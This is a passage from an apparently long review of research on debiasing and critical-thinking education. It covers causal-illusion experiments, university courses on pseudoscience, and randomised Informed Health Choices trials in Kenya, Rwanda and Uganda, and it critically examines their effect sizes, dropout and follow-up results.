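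After explaining both exercises, the instructor applied the ideas to horoscopes, handwriting analysis, the supposed influence of the full moon and the belief that damp weather makes joints ache. Unlike the school workshop, the lesson did not teach students to compare treated and untreated patients.

The trained students still did better in the doctor game. They rated the useless drug lower (*d* = 0.65) and gave it to fewer patients (*d* = 0.79). When Barberia and colleagues controlled for how many patients each student had treated, they detected no further effect of the lesson on the ratings. They think the students transferred the strategy from the puzzle to the game. Withholding the drug can show that patients recover without it, just as trying a number series that should fail if one's first idea is right can show that the idea is wrong.

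General suspicion could also have produced this result, because students who had just learned that their teacher had fooled them might have distrusted the next thing a computer offered them. The experiment did not include an effective drug, so it could not show whether the workshop had improved students' judgment or only made them more doubtful.

To measure belief, the researchers used a Spanish version of Tobacyk's paranormal belief scale. The average total score, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.26 among trained students and 2.33 among the others. The difference was tiny (*d* = 0.08) and not statistically significant. Seven of the eight subscales showed no detectable effect either.

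The exception was belief in precognition (foreseeing the future), where trained students scored lower (*d* = 0.52). The difference remained significant after correcting for the eight subscales tested. But this subscale includes items on astrology and horoscopes, and the lesson had used horoscopes as an example. Barberia and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the result. If so, the students changed their minds about a claim their teacher had just criticised but did not apply the same reasoning to witchcraft or spirits.

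The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on general belief. The 95 percent confidence interval for the total score runs from about 0.5 standard deviations lower in the trained group to 0.3 higher. Even if the survey correlations of about 0.3 between causal illusions and belief were entirely causal, a fall of 0.65 standard deviations in illusions would lower belief by only about 0.2, which a study of this size would usually miss.

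The questionnaire was also a poor match for the task, since it has no subscale on medicine. Existing beliefs are probably harder to change than first impressions, because a student has no opinion of an invented drug but may have believed in ghosts since childhood.

### Whether the trick is necessary

The workshops' designers included the trick to overcome the bias blind spot. Martínez, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues tested whether this step is needed in *A debiasing intervention to reduce the causality bias in undergraduates* (2023). They randomly divided 234 trainee teachers into three groups. The first did the fake personality test and number puzzle before the lesson, the second had only the lesson, and the third played the doctor game before the exercises or the lesson.

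The lesson worked about equally well with and without the trick. The group that was tricked first rated the useless drug lower than the untrained group did (*d* = 0.68), as did the group that had only the lesson (*d* = 0.66). Both trained groups also gave the drug to fewer patients.

The groups differed in how they rated a drug that worked. Students who had only had the lesson rated it about as highly as untrained students did. Students who had been tricked before the lesson rated it lower than the untrained group did (*d* = 0.79), although they had given it to a similar share of their patients and so had similar evidence. The trick seems to have made them doubt good evidence as well as bad. This result casts doubt on the 2018 experiment, which used the same trick and lesson but no effective drug.

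Judging by the published statistics, the analysis included drug ratings from only about 131 of the 234 students, so the finding needs repeating. The workshops with the ferrite bar and the metal ring did not make pupils distrust effective treatments. Martínez and colleagues suggest that this is because those workshops taught pupils how to test a treatment, while the students' lesson dealt with biases more generally. The pupils were also younger, and either difference could be responsible. For the later school study, the researchers kept the trick because pupils enjoy it and schools value it.

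In the three-group study, warning people about a particular trick also made them much less susceptible to it, but did not fully protect them. After the tests, the group that had received only the lesson took the fake personality test and the number puzzle too. They rated the personality report's accuracy at 46 out of 100, compared with 77 and 81 in the groups that had not yet heard the explanation. In the puzzle, 60 percent of them found the rule, compared with 12 and 16 percent in the other groups. About 40 percent still failed, even though an instructor had just discussed the puzzle with them.

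The lessons may change how people interpret evidence as well as how they collect it. This matters because in real life people often see evidence they did not choose, such as other people's recoveries. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* reports that the undergraduate workshop also reduced illusions in a version of the game in which players only watch and do not decide who gets the drug, so treating fewer patients cannot be the whole explanation.

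### Paying for accuracy or explaining the comparison

The workshops combine information with an experience that may motivate people to use it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, tried to separate the two in three online experiments with about 200 people each. In this version of the game, the recovery rate among the 30 patients was 70 percent with or without the drug.

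In the first two experiments, some participants could earn up to £2 on top of a £1 fee if they rated the drug accurately. They lost two pence for every point their rating was from the correct answer, zero. In the first experiment they learned about the bonus just before rating the drug, and in the second before seeing any patients. The bonus had no detectable effect on the ratings in either experiment. Payment can't improve people's answers if they don't realise that they need untreated patients for comparison.

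In the third experiment, some participants instead read a short explanation that people often misjudge causes and that they should compare recovery with and without the drug. Their ratings were about 0.4 standard deviations lower, apparently because they treated fewer patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that this did not test the information alone, because these participants also had a different goal. They had to find out whether the drug worked, while the others had to cure as many patients as possible.

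People's goals may matter a great deal outside the laboratory. A woman with a cold wants to get well, so taking a cheap, harmless pill every time seems sensible. Even if she understands the comparison between treated and untreated colds, she may see no reason to leave some of hers untreated.

The same experiments varied how much money participants had for the drug. Those with a tight budget treated fewer patients in all three experiments, and in the first two they also rated the drug significantly lower. Martínez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a warning about side effects also led people to use a drug less and believe in it less. A remedy's low price and lack of side effects can therefore help make it look effective, because they encourage people to take it all the time.

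*Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, a 2024 paper by Chow, Goldwater and colleagues in Australia, found that written explanations gave only partial protection. In the first two experiments, some participants read why drug trials include patients who get no treatment. In the second, they also practised on three short examples. They then rated a useless drug from −100 (makes the disease worse) to 100 (cures it), where 0 was the correct answer.

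Across both experiments, the explanation lowered ratings by about 7 points on this 200-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 to 14. When 80 percent of patients recovered, participants who had read the explanation still thought on average that the drug helped. The wider scale makes this result more convincing because people could err in either direction. On a scale from 0 to 100, the correct answer is at one end, so any careless or undecided answer looks like an illusion.

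A more basic objection is that high ratings may not be mistakes. Lovibond and colleagues pointed out that instructions for these games rarely explain why some patients get the drug and others don't. A player who only watches might assume that doctors treat the sickest patients. If the treated patients recover as often as the rest, the drug would seem to have helped.

*Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) tested whether the illusion arises because people don't know how patients were assigned. In each of two experiments with 260 people, half were told that a coin toss decided who got the drug. In the second experiment, they also read why researchers assign patients at random and had to answer a question about it correctly before continuing. People who were told about the coin toss gave average ratings of 54.5 and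 50.5 in the two experiments, slightly higher than the 52.5 and 48.0 from people who were not told, so the missing information does not seem to cause the illusion.

The participants' explanations suggest that people can know about natural recovery and still credit a drug when treated patients get better. Nearly nine in ten said that untreated patients had recovered naturally. But when Barreiro and colleagues asked why treated patients had recovered, only 24 percent in the first experiment and 32 percent in the second gave the same reason as for the untreated patients. Most gave at least some of the credit to the drug. Someone with a cold may likewise know that colds clear up by themselves and still credit the pills for her recovery.

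None of these studies observed what people buy. Barreiro and colleagues describe the closest evidence, an experiment by MacFarlane and colleagues in which people bid money for a multivitamin. Participants who saw results for people who had and had not taken it, and read that modern diets already supply enough vitamins, bid less than those who received only general information about the product. But the explanation was about vitamins, so the lower bids don't show that these participants would judge a different remedy any better.

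## University courses that teach critical thinking

A university course lasts months rather than an hour or two, so the teacher can take students through many false claims and have them practise asking the same questions about each. Researchers who evaluate such courses usually ask students what they believe, which most of the experiments with games, tutorials and fake cures did not do. Belief falls a good deal when the teacher criticises particular false claims in class, but hardly at all in most courses that teach only research methods. Students also come to doubt some false claims that the class never discussed, but it is uncertain whether they reason better or have just become more inclined to reject claims in general. When students from a Canadian course answered the same questions a year later, more than half of the drop in belief had disappeared.

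### "Science and Nonsense" at Fresno

Dyer and Hall surveyed 806 students at California State University, Fresno, in the autumn of 2015. Of these, 203 were taking a critical thinking course called "Science and Nonsense", 225 were taking research methods in psychology or in child and family science, and 378 were taking unrelated introductory courses, such as earth science or nutrition. The students rated the 37 unwarranted claims in the first week of the semester and again in the last two weeks. At the start, all but five students believed at least one of the claims, and the average student believed about 12.

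In the main weekly exercise of "Science and Nonsense", a group of students picked a pseudoscientific topic from the teacher's list, consulted the teacher and presented the best arguments of both its supporters and its critics. The other students then wrote an assessment of the topic, identifying fallacies and possible biases and looking for trustworthy sources. The instructions stayed the same each week, and students received written comments before the next assignment. The topics became harder, starting with ones that few students have strong feelings about, such as Bigfoot and ancient astronauts, and ending with homeopathy and climate change denial. For a final paper, each student applied the same method to a topic the class had not covered.

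The average rating fell from 2.6 to 2.0 in "Science and Nonsense" but stayed at 2.7 in the research methods classes and at about 3 in the unrelated ones. The following table shows the "Science and Nonsense" results by type of belief. The third column is the fall divided by the standard deviation at the start, and the last is the share of students whose average fell by at least 0.72 points. Dyer and Hall chose that threshold because changes that large were rare in the unrelated classes.

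| Type of belief | Average, start → end | Fall in standard deviations | Reported *d* | Students with a clear fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 3.4 → 2.5 | 1.34 | 2.38 | 55% |
| Paranormal | 2.3 → 1.6 | 0.92 | 1.97 | 39% |
| Extraordinary life forms | 2.5 → 1.7 | 0.90 | 2.32 | 49% |
| Ghosts | 3.0 → 2.3 | 0.70 | 1.53 | 43% |
| Religious, such as faith healing | 3.0 → 2.4 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 29% |
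| Conspiracy theories | 2.0 → 1.7 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 22% |
| All 37 claims | 2.6 → 2.0 | 0.95 | 2.62 | 39% |

The published averages have only one decimal, so most figures in the third column could be off by 0.1 or a little more. They are still much smaller than the published values of *d*. The conversion formula behind the 2.62 inflates the result in two steps. The first becomes clear when one works backwards from the test statistic *F*:

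average change ÷ standard deviation of the individual changes ≈ √(233.9 ÷ 136) = 1.31

Scores changed by 0.6 on average, and the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.46. That is less than the 0.63 for the scores themselves, because students who believed more than their classmates at the start mostly still did at the end. Dividing the average change by 0.46 instead of 0.63 raises the effect from 0.95 to 1.31. The formula then doubles this to 2.62. Doubling is correct for two separate groups of equal size but not for one group tested twice. In the research methods classes, the same formula gives a *d* of 0.35 for a change too small to show in the rounded averages.

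Students in "Science and Nonsense" believed an average of 10.7 of the claims before the course and 5.9 after it. Belief in the health claims, which included homeopathy, acupuncture and chiropractic as a cure for most ailments, fell most. But the statistical analysis grouped the claim that vaccines cause autism with the conspiracy theories, where belief fell least. Dyer and Hall point out that few students believed the conspiracy theories to begin with, so belief in them had less room to fall.

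### False claims that the class did not discuss

Dyer and Hall tested whether students had changed their minds only about the claims their teacher criticised. They asked each of the three teachers for a list of the topics they had covered. Among the 135 students with complete answers, belief fell by an average of 0.81 points on covered topics and 0.49 points on the others. The first fall is about 1.65 times as large as the second, although Dyer and Hall describe it as double.

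This is some of the best evidence that a lesson about one false claim can weaken belief in another. In the Spanish workshop with the fake personality report, belief fell only for a topic close to one of the lecturer's examples. "Science and Nonsense" lasted far longer and gave students new topics to assess every week, which one would expect to build a habit that carries over to other claims.

Other explanations for the 0.49 need ruling out, though. Each student had studied one uncovered topic for the final paper, but this can't account for much. If a student's belief in one of, say, 20 uncovered topics fell by two points, her average would fall by only 0.1. Some uncovered claims also resemble covered ones. A student who has heard why biologists doubt that Bigfoot exists may stop believing in the chupacabra, a legendary blood-sucking animal, without having learned anything about evidence in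 general. A student who has become suspicious of every odd-sounding statement, or who has guessed what the researchers hope to see, will also lower her ratings of uncovered topics.

Ratings fell by 0.32 points more on covered topics than on uncovered ones. A general shift towards lower ratings can't easily explain this difference, because it would affect both kinds of topic alike. The difference probably comes from the discussion of the particular claims, unless the teachers happened to choose claims on which students change their minds easily.

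A history course in North Carolina produced a similar pattern. NC State's *Critical Thinking Instruction in Humanities Reduces Belief in Pseudoscience* describes the 2017 study by Anne McLaughlin, a psychologist, and Alicia McGill, a historian who designed the course. In two history classes, 58 students studied historical frauds and mysteries and learned to recognise fallacies. Another 59 students took a psychology research methods course without explicit lessons in critical thinking. In the history class for honours students, belief in topics the course covered, such as Atlantis, fell by one point on a seven-point scale. Belief in topics it did not cover, such as the claim that the 11 September 2001 attacks were an inside job, fell by half a point. Beliefs changed less in the other history class and did not change among the research methods students.

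According to Pacific Standard's *America Needs a Crash Course in Critical Thinking*, McLaughlin and McGill concluded that critical thinking skills can carry over to subjects other than the one in which students practise them. The falls in belief on uncovered topics fit that conclusion. In Fresno and North Carolina, they were half, or slightly more than half, as large as the falls on covered topics. But McLaughlin and McGill inferred the skill from the change in belief, and beliefs can change for other reasons.

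A larger course in Nebraska shows how hard it is to decide which topics a class has covered. In *Reducing Pseudoscientific and Paranormal Beliefs in University Students*, Wilson (2018) evaluated a lecture course that he said taught science and critical thinking while directly confronting pseudoscience. The lecturer covered topics including alternative medicine, astrology, ghosts and aliens. In one demonstration, he switched off a flashlight, put it on a table and asked any ghost in the room to turn it on. It came on because he had barely separated the contacts and the plastic housing shrank as it cooled. Students also visited a local stone staircase where, according to legend, nobody can count the same number of steps going up and coming down. They counted the steps and tried to explain any mismatch.

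Of 369 students, 313 answered a modified version of Tobacyk's questionnaire at the start and end of the course. Their average belief ratings fell by 28.9 percent for aliens, 24.4 percent for alternative medicine, 22.2 percent for precognition and 6.8 percent for psychic powers. Ratings for superstition did not change significantly, but most of those items, such as bad luck from a broken mirror, had low ratings from the start.

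Ratings of religious belief fell by 16.8 percent, although the lecturer almost never mentioned religion. Wilson suggests that students may extend thinking about evidence to their personal beliefs. But one of the four religious items is that the soul continues to exist after death, and the course had lectures on near-death experiences and on ghosts and the search for the soul, so the lectures may explain at least part of the fall. It is also hard to see why a general improvement in reasoning would affect belief in God and heaven more than belief in psychics, to whom the course devoted a lecture.

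Students who attended more lectures did not change their beliefs more than students who attended fewer. They may have learned from the staircase exercise and the podcasts they had to review, or the diligent students may have been more sceptical already. But if the lectures had caused most of the change, one would expect some relation between attendance and belief change. Wilson had no comparison group, so he can't tell how much the ratings would have fallen without the course.

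### Is it the reasoning or the refutation?

All three courses mixed general lessons with criticism of particular claims. To separate the effects of the two, researchers need courses that teach reasoning without mentioning pseudoscience. Research methods classes come fairly close. They teach students how to design a study and analyse data, including why a comparison group is necessary. The lack of change in Fresno and North Carolina suggests that students don't apply these principles to homeopathy or astrology unless someone shows them how. However, Stark's research methods course did lower paranormal belief.

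These comparisons are not entirely fair to research methods courses. In Fresno, 93 percent of the research methods students were majoring in social science and nearly all were in their last two years, whereas 91 percent of the students in "Science and Nonsense" were in their first two. Research methods also spends much of its time on statistics and procedure. A general critical thinking course that did not cover pseudoscience might do better.

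*Reducing teachers' unfounded beliefs through critical-thinking education* (Caroti, Adam-Troian and Arciszewski, 2022) compared two groups of secondary school teachers, 130 in all. Both groups attended a session on critical thinking, but only one group's session explained the difference between science and pseudoscience. One month later, the teachers in that group had weaker supernatural beliefs than before (*d* = 1.01) and were less likely to suspect conspiracies (*d* = 0.60) or see patterns where there were none (*d* = 0.34).

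Caroti and colleagues measured something like a bias as well as belief, which few course studies do, and they waited a month. The results favour teaching about pseudoscience over teaching general critical thinking alone. But a fall of one standard deviation after a single session is surprisingly large, about the same as after a semester-long course in Fresno. The researchers did not assign teachers to the groups at random, and the effect sizes come from mixed models, for which *d* can be calculated in several ways. A randomised replication would be more useful than further studies of the same design.

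If courses lower belief by improving reasoning, students should also do better on reasoning tests. McCaffree and Saide combined the results of eight American university courses in which paranormal belief was measured before and after. Critical thinking was also tested in five of them. They converted each significance test to a correlation. The average correlation was 0.67 for the fall in belief and a non-significant 0.08 for the gain in critical thinking.

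The 0.67 measures how consistently students' belief scores fell, not the correlation between reasoning and belief. Like the 2.62, it is inflated because it comes from testing the same students twice. By the usual conversion, the Fresno result would be 0.80. The contrast with 0.08 is still striking, because the reasoning results are inflated in the same way and yet show almost no change. McCaffree and Saide conclude that better thinking was not the reason students abandoned their beliefs.

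That conclusion depends on the tests, which were general examinations of critical thinking and may have missed what students had learned about judging evidence for unusual claims. McCaffree and Saide think the tests are unlikely to have missed a real gain in all five studies. However, some courses on pseudoscience have improved performance on other tests. In a 1998 study described by the Association for Psychological Science, Wesp and Montgomery found that students who took a course examining paranormal claims became better at evaluating flaws in the reasoning of scientific articles.

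The most thorough evidence of this kind comes from *Redesigning a General Education Science Course to Promote Critical Thinking* (Rowe, Gillespie and colleagues, 2015), which compared a new course at Sam Houston State University in Texas with ordinary introductory science courses. Students in the new course worked in small groups on the data from the 1998 paper that started the vaccine-autism scare, then designed a better study. In another case, they used ecology to work out whether a monster could live in Loch Ness. The teachers also covered fallacies, unreliable memories and the reasons people resist unwelcome evidence.

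Students took a critical thinking test with mostly short written answers at the start and end of their course. The graders did not know which course a student had taken or whether a test came from the start or the end. The average score of the 272 students in the new course rose from 15.5 to 19.8 points (*d* = 0.76), while that of the 51 students in the ordinary courses did not change significantly (14.2 to 14.6).

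In many semesters, the test counted towards the grade in the new course, which could have made its students try harder. The comparison is cleaner for autumn 2011, when both kinds of course gave the same extra credit for the test. That semester, 25 students in the new course improved from 13.4 to 17.8 points, while 16 physics students went from 13.9 to 14.6 and 25 chemistry students from 13.2 to 13.7. These groups were small, but they started at about the same level.

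Pseudoscience can be good material for teaching students to reason. However, Rowe and colleagues did not ask whether the students still believed in homeopathy or the Loch Ness monster, and Dyer and Hall did not test reasoning separately. Together, the two studies show that such courses can improve reasoning and can reduce belief in pseudoscience, but they do not show that the same students changed in both ways or that one change led to the other.

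University College Cork's *Critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories* (2025) reports an experiment that directly compared several methods. Training in critical thinking could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but many well-established programmes had no effect or made things worse. This supports general training, at least for conspiracy theories, although the experiment did not test a semester-long course.

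*Determination of Thermal DNA‐Stability With Respect to PCR* describes a laboratory course devoted to a single false claim, that DNA cannot withstand the repeated heating involved in PCR, the method of copying DNA that laboratories used to detect the coronavirus. The 27 undergraduates and 25 school pupils tested this claim themselves. Beforehand, 45 percent of them thought there were problems with PCR, and most of those who trusted it could give no concrete reason. Very few still had doubts afterwards. An experiment can evidently refute a claim and give people grounds for a belief they had held on trust. However, the study had no comparison group, and the survey dealt only with the claim the participants had just tested.

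Together, the studies support refutational teaching as a way to lower belief in the claims a teacher discusses. They provide weaker evidence that it also teaches people to judge new claims, and very little evidence that general lessons in method lower belief by themselves.

### Who enrols and who stays

None of these studies assigned students at random. A student who signs up for "Science and Nonsense" may already be inclined to give up astrology. In Fresno, students in that course held fewer unwarranted beliefs at the start than students in the unrelated classes. They were also more likely to be men and to be majoring in natural science.

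Dyer and Hall answer this objection in several ways. Only belief at the start of the semester and attendance of "Science and Nonsense" helped predict belief at the end. Gender, major and year of study did not. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual curiosity did not change more than others, though one might expect them to if eager students were responsible for the result. Students who already believed less also had less room to change.

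These replies make it unlikely that self-selection explains the whole effect, but they can't rule out that it contributed, because no questionnaire recorded whether students wanted to be persuaded. Students with higher admission test scores tended to show a larger drop in health beliefs, although the correlation was modest (0.29). A compulsory course might therefore achieve less than an elective one, particularly with weaker students.

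Earlier studies have the same limitation. In 1994, Morier and Keeports compared students in a seminar on science and pseudoscience with students in a class on psychology and law. According to the Association for Psychological Science, paranormal belief fell significantly more in the seminar, and did so again when Morier and Keeports repeated the comparison with a second section of the course. The repetition makes a chance result less likely, but the seminar could both times have attracted students who were ready to change their minds.

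Even after allowing for dropout, the average fall in belief was far larger in "Science and Nonsense" than in either of the other groups. Dyer and Hall state that 590 students answered both surveys, but their figures for the three groups add up to 505, or 63 percent of those enrolled. In "Science and Nonsense", 199 students answered the first survey and 144 answered both. If the 55 missing students had not changed their beliefs at all, the average fall would still have been 0.6 × 144 ÷ 199, or 0.43 points, which is about 0.7 standard deviations.

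### Students who give the expected answer

After a semester of "Science and Nonsense", students know which answers are expected of them. This can produce demand effects, which are changes in people's answers that reflect what they think the researcher wants. In Fresno, the teachers never saw the questionnaires. Dyer and Hall add that belief has fallen in studies whether the questionnaires were anonymous, confidential or signed, so fear of the teacher can't be the main explanation.

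But students may give the expected answer even when they aren't afraid of anyone. McCaffree and Saide suggest that some students find it uncomfortable to have their beliefs questioned and report disbelief to end the questioning. Others may want to fit in with the class, or may accept the teacher's view because teachers are usually right. In the last two cases, the belief may actually change, though not through better reasoning. Trusting a knowledgeable teacher is often sensible, but it won't help a former student judge a product in a pharmacy when the only advice comes from the seller.

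Kane, Core and Hunt (2010) tested whether students had become more sceptical or were only writing what the teacher wanted to read, which is known as a demand effect. They used hindsight bias, the tendency to remember earlier opinions as closer to present ones than they were. A student who has become more sceptical should underestimate how much she believed before the course, while a student who is only trying to please the teacher has less reason to do so. Kane and colleagues concluded that paranormal beliefs had changed more than demand effects could explain. However, as Dyer and Hall point out, only 326 of the 578 students completed both questionnaires, and one instructor taught all the classes on the paranormal.

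A related worry is that the people who test these courses often believe in them. One of the three teachers in Fresno was an author of the study. Pasternak (2025), in *Higher education does not teach critical thinking by default*, names Dyer and Hall as members of the Lilienfeld Alliance, a group she co-founded in 2023 to promote refutational courses. Belief fell significantly among the students of all three teachers, so the result does not depend on the teacher who was also an author. Still, a study by people with no stake in the outcome would be more convincing.

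Pasternak also reports that her group found only 58 undergraduate courses in the United States that address misconceptions directly. Most were electives that seldom continued after the professor who started them stopped teaching them. The published results may therefore come from unusually committed teachers, and a university that made such a course compulsory would have to rely on less committed ones too.

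### What the questionnaires leave out

The Fresno figures for topics the course did not cover are the best answer to the objection that the inventory followed the syllabus. But some items in such questionnaires can reasonably be read as true. Wilson's questions on alternative medicine included the statement that modern industrial civilisation exposes our bodies to many types of toxins, and three-quarters of students agreed with it before the course. A student thinking of lead pipes or exhaust fumes should still agree afterwards. A lower rating could mean that a student has seen through the marketing of "detox" products, or that she has become too dismissive of pollution.

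Students in Fresno rated the inventory's 12 scientific facts at the start and end of the semester, but Dyer and Hall do not report whether belief in these facts also fell. This is a more serious limitation because, without that comparison, readers can't tell whether "Science and Nonsense" taught students to tell true claims from false ones or to doubt claims in general.

Telling people to think critically may make them doubt true claims as well as false ones. In an experiment described by the National Institute of Teaching, people told to think critically accepted an average of 6.1 false claims about the brain and learning, compared with 6.4 among people given basic instructions. But the first group also doubted the true statements more, and the two groups were equally good at telling true from false.

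A brief instruction is a poor substitute for a semester's practice, and students in such courses seem to learn more than suspicion. Rowe and colleagues measured acceptance of evolution, a topic many of their students found uncomfortable. It rose from 66.2 to 75.5 points in the new course and did not change in the ordinary ones. The new course had covered evolution in its last week, while the physics and chemistry students had heard nothing about it, so the result is not evidence of transfer. But students who had learned to reject everything would probably not have become more willing to accept a scientific theory. The researchers in Fresno could check for the same pattern in the ratings of the 12 facts, if they still have them.

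### One year later

McCaffree and Saide predict that beliefs will return to their earlier level if students change them mainly because of the classroom. Gray's *University Course Reduces Belief in Paranormal* (1984) reports one of the few follow-ups long enough to test this. Gray taught a 13-week course on the science and pseudoscience of paranormal phenomena at Concordia University in Montreal in 1981, 1982 and 1983, with about 30 students each time. The lectures used paranormal claims to explain the difference between good and bad evidence. About a year after the first two courses ended, 56 of 64 students answered the same questions by telephone.

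The following table gives the percentage of students who said that they believed in a phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Before the course | After the course | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrasensory perception | 85 | 54 | 68 |
| Alien spacecraft | 69 | 51 | 46 |
| Astrology | 55 | 43 | 61 |
| Psychic healing or surgery | 49 | 35 | 43 |
| Miracles | 43 | 46 | 54 |
| Average of all ten phenomena | 56 | 41 | 50 |

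On average, about 60 percent of the fall had disappeared within a year. Belief in astrology was slightly higher than before the course. The first two columns include the 1983 students, whom Gray did not follow up, so the comparison is only approximate.

Gray also surveyed 35 students in other courses in 1982. Their beliefs were similar to those of his own students at the start of the semester, but by the end they were significantly more likely than his students to believe in five of the ten phenomena, including psychic healing. The course therefore probably caused the immediate fall in belief. But he did not question the comparison group again a year later, so he can't tell how far the later rise reflects a general change in opinion among students.

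Gray blames the rise in his former students' belief in the paranormal on magazines, films and television programmes that present it favourably. The pattern also fits what McCaffree and Saide would expect from students who had adopted a teacher's views and then left his class. Demand effects might have hidden some of the rise, because Gray made the first year's telephone calls himself and his former students would have found it easier to tell a stranger that they believed in ghosts again.

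However, belief in extrasensory perception and alien spacecraft remained significantly lower in both years. Gray had spent the most time on these topics, and spending more time on a claim may make the effect of refuting it last longer. If so, a course that covers 20 remedies briefly may do less for students a year later than one that examines a few thoroughly.

Newer studies have larger samples but no comparable follow-up. Bishop and colleagues' Florida students still judged arguments better after 16 months, but nobody asked them about pseudoscience. Wilson wanted to check whether his students' beliefs would return to their old level, but the university's anonymity rules barred him from contacting them again. In Fresno, the researcher who collected the questionnaires destroyed the link between names and answers. That protected students who might otherwise have written what their teacher wanted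 to read, but it also meant that nobody could find out what the same students believed a year later. Gray's students in 1981 marked their anonymous forms with a number of their own so that he could match their answers from before and after the course. A later survey could use such numbers too, if students remember them.

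## Large randomised trials of lessons on judging health claims

Researchers in the Informed Health Choices project, an international group that develops lessons on judging claims about treatments, ran randomised trials with thousands of schoolchildren in East Africa and questioned them again a year later. None of the university teachers assigned students to their courses at random, and hardly any questioned them again after a year. The project's lessons teach general principles and use false claims only as examples. The main outcome was the score on a reasoning test, the first step from training to behaviour, but the researchers also asked students about health claims they had met outside class.

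### Nine principles and eighteen questions

The project's researchers have listed 49 principles for judging claims about treatments. With local teachers and students, they chose nine for lower secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, which Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025) list in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*. In simpler words, they are:

- Treatments can do harm as well as good.
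- Large, dramatic effects are rare.
- Personal experience alone is weak evidence for most claims.
- A new or technologically impressive treatment may be no better than the alternatives.
- A treatment is not necessarily safe or effective because many people use it or have used it for decades.
- Finding out what a treatment does requires a comparison.
- Small studies can mislead.
- The groups in a comparison should be as similar as possible.
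- Benefits and savings have to be weighed against harms and costs.

At least two of the nine apply directly to the woman with the cold. The Spanish school workshops also taught the need for comparison, but they began with a trick, while these lessons use ordinary class discussion, group work and quizzes.

Teachers attended a workshop of two or three days and then taught ten lessons in one school term. Each lesson was supposed to take 40 minutes, but the average was 69 minutes in Uganda (Ssenyonga, Lewin and colleagues, 2024, *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*) and 74 minutes in a parallel study in Kenya (Chesire, Oxman and colleagues, 2024, *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*). In Kenya, the lesson on why researchers form groups at random took two hours. Kenyan teachers found that lesson and the one on sample size the hardest, and some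 asked how large a sample needs to be.

The test has 18 multiple-choice questions, two for each principle. The following question is invented, but it tests one of the same principles.

Amina has a cough. She drinks ginger tea every day, and after a week the cough is gone. She says that ginger tea cures coughs. How sure can we be that she is right?

- A: Very sure, because the tea worked for her.
- B: Not very sure, but we could be if many of her friends drank the tea and got well too.
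- C: Not very sure, because we don't know whether the cough would have gone without the tea.

The right answer is C. Answer A relies on a single experience. Answer B relies on the friends' recoveries, but their coughs, like Amina's, might have cleared up by themselves.

Students needed nine correct answers out of 18 to pass. The researchers set this mark with standard methods for estimating what a student with a basic grasp of the material should score, but it is low. A student who guesses every answer gets about six right on average and has roughly an 11 percent chance of passing. A student who knows five answers and guesses the other 13 can expect to get about 9.3 right (5 + 13/3). The researchers therefore also counted how many students got at least 14 right, which they called mastery and which almost nobody achieves by guessing.

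The same team developed the lessons and the test. Every question covers a principle the trained students had just studied, so the test measures near transfer.

### Results after a term and a year

The researchers picked 244 schools at random in the regions they studied and randomly assigned half of them to receive the lessons. The other schools kept to the normal curriculum. One class in each school took part, and 11,344 students, aged about 16 on average, took the test at the end of the term in 2022. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combines the results from the three countries.

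At the end of the term, 58.1 percent of trained students and 25.7 percent of untrained students passed. After adjustment for differences between the schools, the lessons raised the pass rate by 33.3 percentage points. A year later, 52.6 percent of trained students and 28.7 percent of untrained students passed, an adjusted difference of 25.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 21.1 to 30.0). The effect was largest in Rwanda, where 50.5 percent of trained students and 19.5 percent of untrained students passed after a year (Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues, 2025, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*). It was smallest in Kenya, where the pass rates were 53.2 and 32.2 percent.

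After a year, trained students got about nine of the 18 questions right on average, and untrained students got seven. The adjusted difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, slightly more than the usual effect of successful debiasing, and few debiasing studies have waited a year to measure the effect. But nearly half of the trained students failed the test, and only 15.5 percent reached mastery, compared with 2.4 percent of untrained students.

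Chesire and colleagues estimate that students retained 88 percent of what they had learned. They subtract the share of students who would pass by guessing from the trained students' pass rates and divide the later result by the earlier one:

(52.6 − 10.8) ÷ (58.1 − 10.8) = 0.88

This calculation leaves out the untrained students, who did slightly better the second time. The trained students' lead over them fell from 33.3 to 25.6 points, so about 77 percent of the lessons' effect on the pass rate remained.

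After correcting for an error in the published table, students retained about 89 percent of what they had learned about dramatic effects being rare, much the same as for the other principles. The table shows them retaining only half because it gives the share who answered both questions on this principle correctly after a year as 21.3 percent, when 1,270 of 4,324 is 29.4 percent.

About 27 percent of the students did not take the second test, probably because many had changed schools or dropped out. In Kenya, the missing students had scored about 5 percent lower on the first test than those who stayed, so the one-year pass rates may be somewhat too high. This affects the comparison between trained and untrained students less, because similar shares of the two groups were missing (26.5 and 27.9 percent). Even if the extra missing students in the control schools had all scored very well, the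 trained students' average would still have been about 11 percentage points higher. Two outside assessors nevertheless lowered their rating of the evidence from high to moderate certainty.

As in the Spanish school study, classmates' results are not independent, but here the confidence intervals account for this. Chesire and colleagues calculate that their 8,298 students gave about as much information about the pass rate as 1,324 independent students would have.

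The untrained teachers' scores show that ordinary teacher training does not cover the principles. In Rwanda, where the trials recruited science teachers, only 14 of the 35 untrained teachers who took the test a year later passed, compared with 31 of the 35 trained ones.

### Younger children and their parents

The project had earlier tried similar lessons with younger children. Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, randomly assigned 120 Ugandan primary schools to receive the lessons or not. The children, mostly aged 10 to 12, studied 12 principles in nine 80-minute lessons, using a comic-book story and an exercise book.

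Some of these children's parents joined a separate trial. Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents*, randomly assigned 675 parents to hear either a podcast about nine principles or ordinary public health announcements. Research assistants visited weekly for seven to ten weeks and played two episodes each time. Parents could take the test by listening to the questions in Luganda, a local language, because nearly half of them had no more than primary education.

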